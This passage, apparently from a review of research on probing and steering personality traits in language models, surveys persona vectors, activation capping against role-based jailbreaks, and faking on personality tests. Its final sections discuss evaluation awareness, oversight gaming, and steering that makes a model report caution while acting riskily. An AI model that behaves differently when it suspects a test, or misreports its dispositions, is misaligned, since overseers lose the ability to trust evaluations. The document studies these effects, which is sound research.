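An intervention called activation capping provides the strongest evidence that the axis matters for behavior. The researchers set a minimum position on the axis and, whenever the activations fell below it, added just enough of the axis to bring them back to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, for example, they would add 3 to a position of 2 and leave a position of 6 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the settings using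 the same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

### Predicting which task a model will choose

The labels can also come from behavior. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which task in a pair to complete, much as Wang and colleagues did. The pool of 6,000 tasks included math problems, real user requests and harmful requests. The researchers calculated a preference score for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the score from the activations at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

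The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual preference scores. To test the probe on new topics, the researchers trained it on 13 of the 14 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe could reach such figures just by recognizing what a task is about, since models tend to avoid harmful requests and choose creative ones. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers and doesn't choose between tasks. The probes on the two chat models predicted better, and by a wider margin on new topics, so the activations probably contain information about the model's preferences beyond the description of the task.

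Personas allow a harder test because they can value the same task differently from the default assistant. When Gemma was prompted to play a cruel character called Damien Kross, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of +0.24. It would have done worse if it had only predicted the assistant's preferences, so Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas share some of their representation of preferences.

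The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The researchers also trained a probe on each of six personas and applied it to the activations of the other five. Each probe mostly predicted the preferences of the persona it was trained on. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's preferences and 0.43 with those of the active persona.

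In another test, the researchers added prewritten replies that complied with either a harmful request or a matching harmless one. Under the default assistant, the probe scored the harmless version 4.52 points higher. Under the cruel persona, it scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher, while the text encoder still scored the harmless one higher. This is the clearest sign that the probe tracks a change in preference, but the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

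The probe may also measure more than preference. It separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as a success because they think the model represents truth as good. But the probe would give the same result if it measured something broader, such as whether a text suits the current speaker. Prompting Gemma to play a compulsive liar reversed the separation, which fits either interpretation.

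### Directions taken from reasons

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that activation directions derived from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or finished replies may capture how a trait sounds in text rather than the tendency behind it. They instead propose "Behavioral Mode Axes", which come from opposing reasons for acting in a concrete situation.

The researchers wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible courses of action. In one, six bags of groceries are mixed up on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can sort them first or leave them and take out items as needed. For each option, they constructed a rationale that explains its appeal. The axis is the difference between the activations for the two rationales, averaged over many scenarios. They built a second axis the same way from the final answers.

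Both axes moved Llama 3.1 8B from sorting the groceries to leaving them, but the model explained the choice differently. It described leaving them as spontaneous and flexible with the axis built from rationales, but said it wasn't in the mood to unpack with the axis built from answers. Liu and colleagues call the second result "trait drift" because the choice is the intended one but the motive has changed from flexibility to laziness. Across 20 behavioral patterns, the average cosine between the two axes was 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two reasonable ways to build an axis for the same behavior can therefore give quite different results.

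The main test used new scenarios and seven open models. On average, the models chose the target option 21% of the time without steering, 83% with steering towards it and 10% with steering away from it. The researchers built the axes only from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, but the axes also worked when the model advised a user or carried out a task. The average difference between steering towards the target option and steering away from it fell from 80 percentage points in the original setting to 67 in tasks.

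These axes change held-out choices, but the study doesn't use them to predict any. A buyer therefore can't use its results to judge how organized a particular model is. Researchers could turn the organization axis into a measure by recording a model's position on it as the model reads a new scenario, before it answers, and checking whether that position predicts its choice.

Liu and colleagues measure behavior by counting choices in the scenarios. These counts were highly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios. They differed from questionnaire scores by 23 percentage points on average. The difference was largest for acting rashly when upset, where models often scored higher on the questionnaire than in the scenarios. STAR found the opposite for impulsiveness in general. The result seems to depend heavily on which choices count as impulsive.

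The method also keeps parts of the questionnaire. The 20 patterns come from human inventories, and the rationales are first-person accounts of what appeals to the speaker. The researchers wrote each rationale to fit an option that was already fixed, so it may not resemble whatever leads a model to choose that option on its own.

### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can accurately predict a trait from activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose two activations both rise whenever a character is outgoing, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second can still predict extraversion accurately, even though changing that activation doesn't change what the model writes.

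In Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe may accurately read a preference direction that has little influence on the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues steered both Gemma and Qwen by adding the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. Between the two steering extremes, the chance of choosing the favored task moved by 94 percentage points in Gemma but by 6 in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate in Qwen. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each token through only some parts of its network, which may weaken this kind of steering. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that its direction influences choices.

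The table shows what several interventions did to Gemma's choices.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the preference direction to one task and subtract it from the other | Choice of the favored task moves from about 1% to 99% as the strength goes from negative to positive |
| Do the same with a random direction | No effect |
| Remove the preference direction from every token | 98–99% of choices stay the same |
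| Remove a random direction from every token | About 75–96% of choices stay the same |
| Paste in end-of-prompt activations from a run with the tasks in the opposite order | Most choices flip, but only within a narrow range of layers |

The random direction in the second row is a control, since any large enough disturbance can change a model's output. It had no effect, so the preference direction's effect isn't just the result of disturbing the network. But steering shows only that the model responds when researchers add a direction, often in larger amounts than the model would produce on its own.

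Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it, and Gemma apparently doesn't. Gilg and colleagues suggest that other directions contain enough of the same information for the model to choose as before. A new probe trained on the activations without that direction predicted new tasks almost as well, although it no longer generalized to new topics. The fourth row is harder to explain, because a random direction among 5,376 dimensions should normally contain very little of what the model uses. Until someone explains why removing a random direction disrupts choices more, the removal test is difficult to interpret.

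The last intervention copies everything the model has computed at one token, without using a probe. It can therefore show where the model holds its choice, but not which direction represents it.

No comparable set of controls exists for the Big Five directions. Frising and Balcells did compare them with the directions of greatest variation in the activations, but those did not steer the model's choices at all, so not just any prominent direction would work. To test whether the model uses the extraversion direction in ordinary text, researchers could remove it, tell the model to play an outgoing character, and have people rate the replies.

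Control test results also apply only to the model version that researchers tested. Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to be a sadist, and it picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. A probe trained on each version predicted that version's preferences well, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the assistant's probe had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Probes transferred better in a small Llama model with milder changes of character, so retraining doesn't always break a probe. Still, a developer who kept using the old probe after a harmful change in training could miss the change entirely unless they checked the new version's choices.

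## Trait vectors used to read and to change behaviour

The Big Five probes were trained on scores from a questionnaire. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that needs only a written description of the trait. The method finds a direction in the model's activations, called a persona vector, that researchers can use to score the trait and to change it.

### From a description to a vector

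Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the method to build an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. They described altruistic replies as emphasizing "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, for example about charity or helping coworkers.
3. Qwen answered every dilemma under ten instructions, five that told it to put others first and five that told it to put self-interest first.
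4. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each reply's altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.
5. They recorded the activations for each remaining reply and averaged them over its tokens.
6. They subtracted the selfish reply's activations from the altruistic reply's in each pair, and averaged the differences.

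If P and N are the activations for the altruistic and the selfish reply at one layer, the vector is

v = average of (P − N) over the pairs kept

This is called difference-of-means extraction. The vector has two uses. Projecting new activations a onto it gives a trait score, and adding a multiple β of it to the activations steers the model:

score = a · v

steered activations = a + βv

The score is calculated in the same way as a linear probe's, but the weights come from a subtraction instead of a regression.

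In this invented example, the model has only two activations.

| Dilemma | Altruistic reply (rating) | Selfish reply (rating) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a coworker | (5, 2) (90) | (2, 1) (10) | (3, 1) |
| Giving to charity | (3, 4) (80) | (2, 3) (20) | (1, 1) |
| Volunteering | (2, 4) (35) | (1, 1) (15) | Dropped |

The vector is the average of the first two differences, (2, 1). A new reply with activations (1, 2) gets a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Steering with β = 1 changes its activations to (3, 3), which have a score of 9.

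Adding (2, 1) always raises the score by 2² + 1² = 5, so a higher projection at the steered layer doesn't show that steering worked. Researchers have to check what the model writes or does.

### How well projections predict a judge's ratings

Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and projected the models' activations at the end of the prompt onto the trait's vector, before the model had written anything. The projections correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with a judge's ratings of the replies that followed. Most of this correlation came from the contrast between encouraging and discouraging prompts, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. The method is therefore better at detecting that someone has told a model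 to be sycophantic than at predicting which of two ordinary conversations will bring out more sycophancy.

They also fine-tuned many copies of the models on different datasets and measured how far each copy's activations had moved along a trait's vector. This shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the judge's ratings of that trait. Shifts along other traits' vectors also correlated with the ratings, at 0.34 to 0.86, so some of the predictive power must come from something the traits share, such as a general change for the worse.

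*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers an explanation for why a vector built from prompts can track the effects of training. Fine-tuning can have the effect of adding one fixed vector to the activations on every input. If that vector points in the same direction as the persona vector, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. This could be why training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

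Projections agree with prompts more readily than with behavior. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts that expressed traits at five levels, and the projections rose roughly in line with the level. This shows that the projections reflect how strongly a prompt describes a trait, but the model's replies could still fail to follow the prompt.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) checks trait directions without an LLM judge. The researchers built 385 directions and projected the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters onto them. They hadn't used any of these characters to build the directions. They then compared each character's profile with the ratings people had given that character in an online quiz. Across all 385 traits, the median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. For the 195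 best-defined traits, the median was 0.40.

The quotes contain almost no trait words, so the directions must pick up something subtler than vocabulary. However, a famous line may identify its character, and the directions may then reflect that character's reputation. As with probes, the study also measures how well a model represents someone else's personality, which is different from the assistant's own disposition.

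### What steering shows about causes

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that two probe directions in the same layer predicted their targets equally well, but only one changed the model's behavior when the researchers added it. Steering is therefore a stronger test than prediction. If adding a vector makes replies more sycophantic, and adding random vectors of the same size doesn't, the direction can cause sycophancy.

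Producing flattery by adding a large vector doesn't show that the direction causes sycophancy when nobody intervenes, because the vector could act through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found evidence of such a difference. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, then computed the activations for the same reply with and without the prompt. They subtracted one from the other to get the prompt's contribution at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, this contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Standard steering adds the same vector at every token, so it doesn't reproduce the effect of even a simple instruction. They then trained a steering method to vary its strength from token to token as a prompt does, and it steered better than existing methods.

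A more direct test of whether the model normally uses a direction is to remove it and see whether the behavior becomes rarer. *The Steerable Self* compares adding and removing directions for Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding a direction raised the judge's trait scores by about 25%, but removing one didn't work reliably, much as Gilg and colleagues had found with Gemma's preference direction. A failed removal leaves the claim that the model normally uses the direction unsupported, though it doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant.

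Finding a vector that steers an assistant also reveals little about the assistant's character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from versions of OLMo-3-7B that long predate its training as an assistant, and found that these vectors still steered the finished assistant. Models seem to learn these directions from ordinary text about people.

### Ratings, projections and moves in games

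A judge rates how a reply sounds, which may differ from what the model does. Sun and Zhang tested this with economic games in which a reply contains both a justification and a move. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. For each reply, they recorded the judge's rating, the projection onto the altruism vector, and the move.

Sun and Zhang first compared the measures without steering, using 50 replies per game under each of the ten instructions and under no instruction. Instructions to be altruistic raised the ratings, the projections and the amounts given. Instructions to be selfish made little difference compared with no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not lie on the same line as altruism. They report averages for each type of instruction, so it is unclear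 whether, under the same instruction, replies with higher projections also contain more generous moves.

Steering towards altruism strongly affected some moves. With β = 3, the average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55. The justifications also changed. "Utility" appeared an average of 1.5 times per reply at β = −3 but almost never at β = 3, where "kind" appeared about once per reply.

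The table shows how ratings and moves compared under steering.

| Game and steering | Judge's rating | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, towards altruism | Rises | Larger gift |
| Apology, towards altruism | Triples | Payment rises by 50% |
| Dictator and Ultimatum, strongly away from altruism | No clear rise | Larger offer |
| Trust after a betrayal, towards forgiveness | Rises | Smaller amount sent |

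In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. The difference in this game is weak evidence that what the model says doesn't match what it does, because the payment can't exceed $100 and so couldn't have tripled if it started above $33.

The forgiveness results are more convincing because the judge's ratings and the model's moves went in opposite directions. In the Trust Game, the model sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. After a betrayal, a model steered strongly towards forgiveness spoke of rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious $30 or so. The judge rated this response as very forgiving. Without steering, the model tended to sympathize with the partner's difficulties and send more.

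Someone can forgive a partner and still be careful with money, so the amount sent isn't a pure measure of forgiveness. But steering towards forgiveness also made the model's choices less forgiving in a game where it could pay $5 to fine a partner $15 for taking too much.

This may be because Sun and Zhang built the vector from replies to dilemmas, sorted by the judge's ratings of how forgiving they sounded. The vector may capture the language of reconciliation better than the decision to reconcile. They also report no comparison with random vectors. Strong steering away from altruism increased gifts too, so some of the changes may come from disturbing the model, which became less coherent at high strengths.

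### Vectors that change only the self-description

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) included the random vectors in a study of risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, and found a sharper split. They built directions in nine ways for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the card task and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. They measured self-report with the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about risky activities, and kept the two kinds of measure in separate conversations to rule out priming.

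An effect counted only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met both conditions.

| Source of the direction | Effects on choices | Effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker or a Big Five profile | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Instructions for the specific task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
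| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |

One of the methods in the first row follows Chen and colleagues' procedure, with "risk-seeking and bold" as the trait. It changed the models' self-descriptions but not the number of cards they turned over, even at up to eight times the strength.

The task instructions may not be a real exception, because one of them told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", and a vector built from it may encode large numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for quantities and other surface cues, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random directions.

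These results are compatible with the larger gifts in the Dictator Game. Sun and Zhang instructed the model to put others first at its own expense, and giving money away is almost an example of that, whereas a description of a bold person doesn't mention turning over cards. A persona vector may therefore mainly change behaviour that closely resembles the description, which is a serious limit if a disposition is supposed to hold across many situations.

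The researchers also combined a vector for choices with a reversed vector for self-report. Between 69% and 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, moved the model's choices and self-description in opposite directions. Someone with access to the weights could make a model describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to check such a model.

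### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies of persona vectors cover a few traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits come from four settings: talking with a patient, teaching young children, carrying out tasks as an agent, and general conversation.

For each trait, they measured the judge's average rating without steering and how much it rose at the maximum strength, both on a scale from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

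- **Natural** traits score at least 70 without steering and gain at most 10 points.
- **Steerable** traits score below 70 and gain at least 10 points.
- **Intractable** traits score below 70 and gain less, or the model refuses to write the examples needed for a vector.

The numbers in the last two columns are natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order.

| Setting | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
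|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General conversation | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic tasks | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The count for gpt-oss-20b leaves out "evil" because the model refused to write evil examples. Steering also had little effect on its four other intractable traits in general conversation, whereas it shifted nearly every trait in Qwen. In both models, exaggerated styles such as hyperbole increased most, and sycophancy and hallucination also increased a lot.

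A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable. All six natural traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were among those seven. This suggests that the models' defaults broadly match what their developers trained them to do. The psychologist's judgement is a useful check from outside the network, although it is only one person's opinion.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering affects departures from a model's defaults but hardly changes the defaults themselves. This is partly an effect of the scale, because a trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points. The vectors also contribute little to the audit's labels, which depend mostly on judge ratings of unsteered replies. A quick screen that used only those ratings, plus any refusal to write examples, gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5%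 in gpt-oss-20b.

Those ratings depend on the questions as well as the model. One question for resourcefulness describes a teammate who has stopped work because of ambiguous instructions as a deadline approaches, and asks how the model would proceed. Almost any helpful answer would sound resourceful, which may explain why all nine agentic traits came out as natural in both models.

A low rating without steering and a high rating with it also don't yet show that a model "suppresses" a trait. The vector might push any model towards hyperbole, whether or not training had held hyperbole back. Comparing each model with its base version would help to separate these cases, and steering with random vectors would show how much of the increase in the rating is specific to the trait. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use random vectors and that gpt-oss-20b judged both itself and the other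 model, though its ratings followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Researchers often speak of "the" direction for honesty or altruism. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't identify a unique one. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output is approximately

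change in output ≈ β × J v

where J is a table of numbers that describes how the output responds to each activation. If there is a direction n for which J n = 0, adding n to the activations changes nothing in the output. Then J(v + n) = J v, so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n works equally well, which gives infinitely many vectors.

Suppose the later layers respond only to the sum of two activations. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both raise the sum by 2, so they steer identically although they are at right angles. They are very different as measures, however:

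| Text's activations | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 8 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 2 | 8 |

The two vectors rank the texts in opposite orders, so successful steering doesn't show that a vector's projections measure the trait well. Showing that requires a separate test on new texts.

The argument is sound for small changes, but the experiments support it less firmly. For each of five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, Venkatesh and Kurapath built one vector from the difference of means and another from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they pointed in different directions. Yet the average trait scores of the steered texts never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

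Two weak vectors would also produce similar texts, so this result means little unless both vectors clearly changed the trait. The most striking case, the pair with a cosine of −0.54, needs particular caution because two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should tend to have opposite effects if both work mainly through the component they share.

Their other main test adds a random direction at right angles to the original vector. The trait scores again barely changed in most comparisons, although in one, truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. The random direction still affected the output in a way that the trait classifiers did not detect. It changed the scores for the next token by 85–105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and by 54–84% as much in Llama.

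The risk-taking study provides better evidence, because vectors from task instructions and vectors from the model's own choices both changed behaviour more than random directions did. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each kind of vector everything it shared with the other, the vectors kept 92% of their effect on average. A change in risky choices therefore has more than one possible internal cause, although the two kinds of vector aren't alternative directions for the same trait, since some of the instruction vectors' effect came from quantity cues. The two axes that Liu and colleagues built for each behaviour are a similar case.

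### Vectors for different traits overlap

Conversely, one vector can affect several traits. In the altruism example, suppose the vector for a second trait is (1, 2). Adding the altruism vector (2, 1) raises the second trait's score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, compared with 5 for the altruism score. A researcher who looked only at the second score would conclude that the second trait had changed.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found that the directions for the Big Five traits in Llama and Mistral models depend substantially on one another. Making the directions perpendicular didn't guarantee that the traits changed independently. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that this limits how far anyone can control one trait at a time.

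In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness also made replies more careless, though the effect on nervousness was larger. Some overlap is expected, since the Big Five are correlated in people too. It becomes a measurement error when two traits are correlated in the vectors but not in the model's behaviour. The study that compared equally accurate directions suggests that the overlap can be large, since its search for five separate traits of an agent mostly found one, the tendency to act instead of asking first.

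*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vectors for single traits can be added to represent a combination of traits. The traits are eight "functions" from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as introverted thinking and extraverted intuition. Many psychologists doubt the theory, and the researchers use it only as a convenient set of labels.

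Three small models each played more than 2,100 fictional characters and answered a questionnaire in character. The vector for a function is the difference between the average activations of its ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. The researchers built joint vectors for pairs of functions in the same way, using the sum of each character's two scores. They then fitted a weighted sum of two single-function vectors to each joint vector as closely as possible and measured the length of the remainder. A remainder of 0 means a perfect fit, and 1 means that the single-function vectors account for none of the joint vector.

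| Vectors used to explain the joint vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Comparison with random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The matching functions explain much, but not all, of each joint vector, so adding an altruism vector to a caution vector may not produce the direction for a cautious altruist. The unrelated functions explain much more than noise does, which means that all the vectors share a component. If the eight directions were independent, the unrelated functions would explain almost nothing.

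The scoring of the questionnaire could account for some of this component. Agreement with statements in favor of a function counts for 0.7 of the score, and disagreement with statements against it for only 0.3. A character that agrees one point more with every statement therefore gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on a scale that spans 4, or 10 points out of 100, on all eight functions. Llama with neither steering nor a character scored between 75 and 90 on every function, which also looks like a habit of agreeing. Characters with this habit would be overrepresented among the highest scorers for each function, so every vector would point partly towards agreement.

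Zai and colleagues also judge steering by the steered model's answers to the same questionnaire. They recognize that a higher score shows only that the model reports more of a function, not that a person would notice a difference in its replies.

### Trait names, definitions and verdicts

Most persona vectors don't depend on a questionnaire, but someone still has to choose a trait, such as forgiveness, and write a definition of it. Sun and Zhang's definition includes a willingness "to restore trust after it has been broken", and their steered model talked about restoring trust. A definition that mentioned waiving a penalty might have produced a vector with a different effect in the punishment game. A basic test of reliability would be to build several vectors from different definitions of the same trait and check whether they give the same scores.

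To get examples of forgiving replies, researchers tell the model to be forgiving, so the vector reflects how the model portrays a forgiving speaker. This is close to asking it to play a character, and assigned characters have generally changed models' self-descriptions more than their choices.

The same judge selects which examples to keep and rates the steered replies. If it scores warm language as forgiveness, the vector will point towards warm language, and the steered replies will be rated as forgiving, so the vector will appear to work. A different judge for the ratings could share the bias.

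Kocielnik and colleagues avoided both the definition and the judge by building vectors from the models' own choices. They compared the activations for card games in which a model tended to turn over many cards with those for games in which it turned over few. But a model should turn over more cards when a game has fewer loss cards, so the vector may represent favorable odds rather than a willingness to take risks. These vectors had by far the largest effects on behavior in the task that produced them, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task.

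## Faking, recognised tests and assigned personas

Models give socially approved answers when they recognise a personality questionnaire. Scenarios, choices and probes don't require a model to describe itself, but it could still adapt its answers to whoever seems to be assessing it.

### Incentives on a scenario test

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested this with TRAIT, the situational judgement test that scores how often a model picks options high on a trait. They gave its roughly 3,000 questions on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

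The baseline prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts gave the model a reason to distort its answers without telling it to.

| Setting | Reason to look good | Reason to look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Applying to work at a psychological treatment centre | Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees |
| Court | Assessment of readiness to return to society | Assessment that could lead to treatment instead of harsh punishment |

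Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when given a reason to look good, most consistently in the job setting. When given a reason to look bad, most raised both scores for the restructuring job, but the court results were mixed. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored close to zero and could not go much lower.

The paper also reports an index of direction, which can make a small shift look large because it counts only the answers that changed. If 10 of 1,000 answers go from low to high and none go the other way, the index is 0.91 out of a possible 1, even though the trait score rises by only one percentage point.

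To test whether models could produce high scores, Popa and colleagues then told them to look bad. The job prompt asked for a "ruthless strategic profile", and most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points. The court prompt told them to simulate severe psychological impairment. This had a smaller effect, perhaps because manipulating people isn't an obvious sign of impairment.

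A scenario test is therefore easy to fake on request. The 70-point rise mostly shows that the model follows instructions, since "ruthless" and "strategic" nearly define Machiavellianism. The unprompted shifts matter more for measurement, because a company's own instructions to an assistant may contain similar cues. But these shifts aren't clearly faking either, since a model that picks harsher options for a job that requires harsh decisions may be adapting its advice to the job.

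The study used one wording per condition, although TRAIT answers can change with the instruction template. A second neutral prompt would show how much the dark-trait scores change without any incentive.

### How often models recognise a test

Popa and colleagues announced the assessment in the prompt. A model can also recognise a test without being told. Researchers call this ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness", without implying anything about whether the model has experiences.

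One way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to ask it to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this, and Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated it with 500 chat transcripts and 37 open models. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the original study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for a tenfold increase in model size.

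Much of the models' skill at recognising tests came from recognising their format. When Nayan and colleagues varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Models can still recognise personality tests this way, because a list of fixed options is a conspicuous format.

Most figures for the most capable models come from reading the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of the model by OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research. OpenAI had the model use simulated tools to continue real coding tasks from its own staff. Apollo used scenarios designed to bring out deception and sabotage.

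| Model | Setting | Reasoning shows awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Continued coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Continued coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's scenarios | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's scenarios | 50.6% |

The rate in the original coding traffic was 0.76%. That traffic came from a mix of models, so the gap between 0.76% and 9.6% could reflect Astra's own tendencies as well as flaws in the simulation.

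Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes its figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts only transcripts in which awareness of the test affected a choice, whether or not the model mentioned the test.

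Models seldom say that they recognise a test, even when a probe can detect it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, once for a real user and once for an evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would draw a comment about being tested, with correlations below 0.19. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it didn't recognise one.

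### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. A second model labels the reasoning as one or the other, but OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

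Experiments that vary what the model is told about its situation are more informative. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real. Both statements may simply make the request seem more serious. A researcher who tested only the grader statement could therefore mistake general caution for a reaction to being tested.

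Other researchers change a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering that suppressed directions linked to tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with human misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in which the effects differed between models in size and direction. The same paper also cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly.

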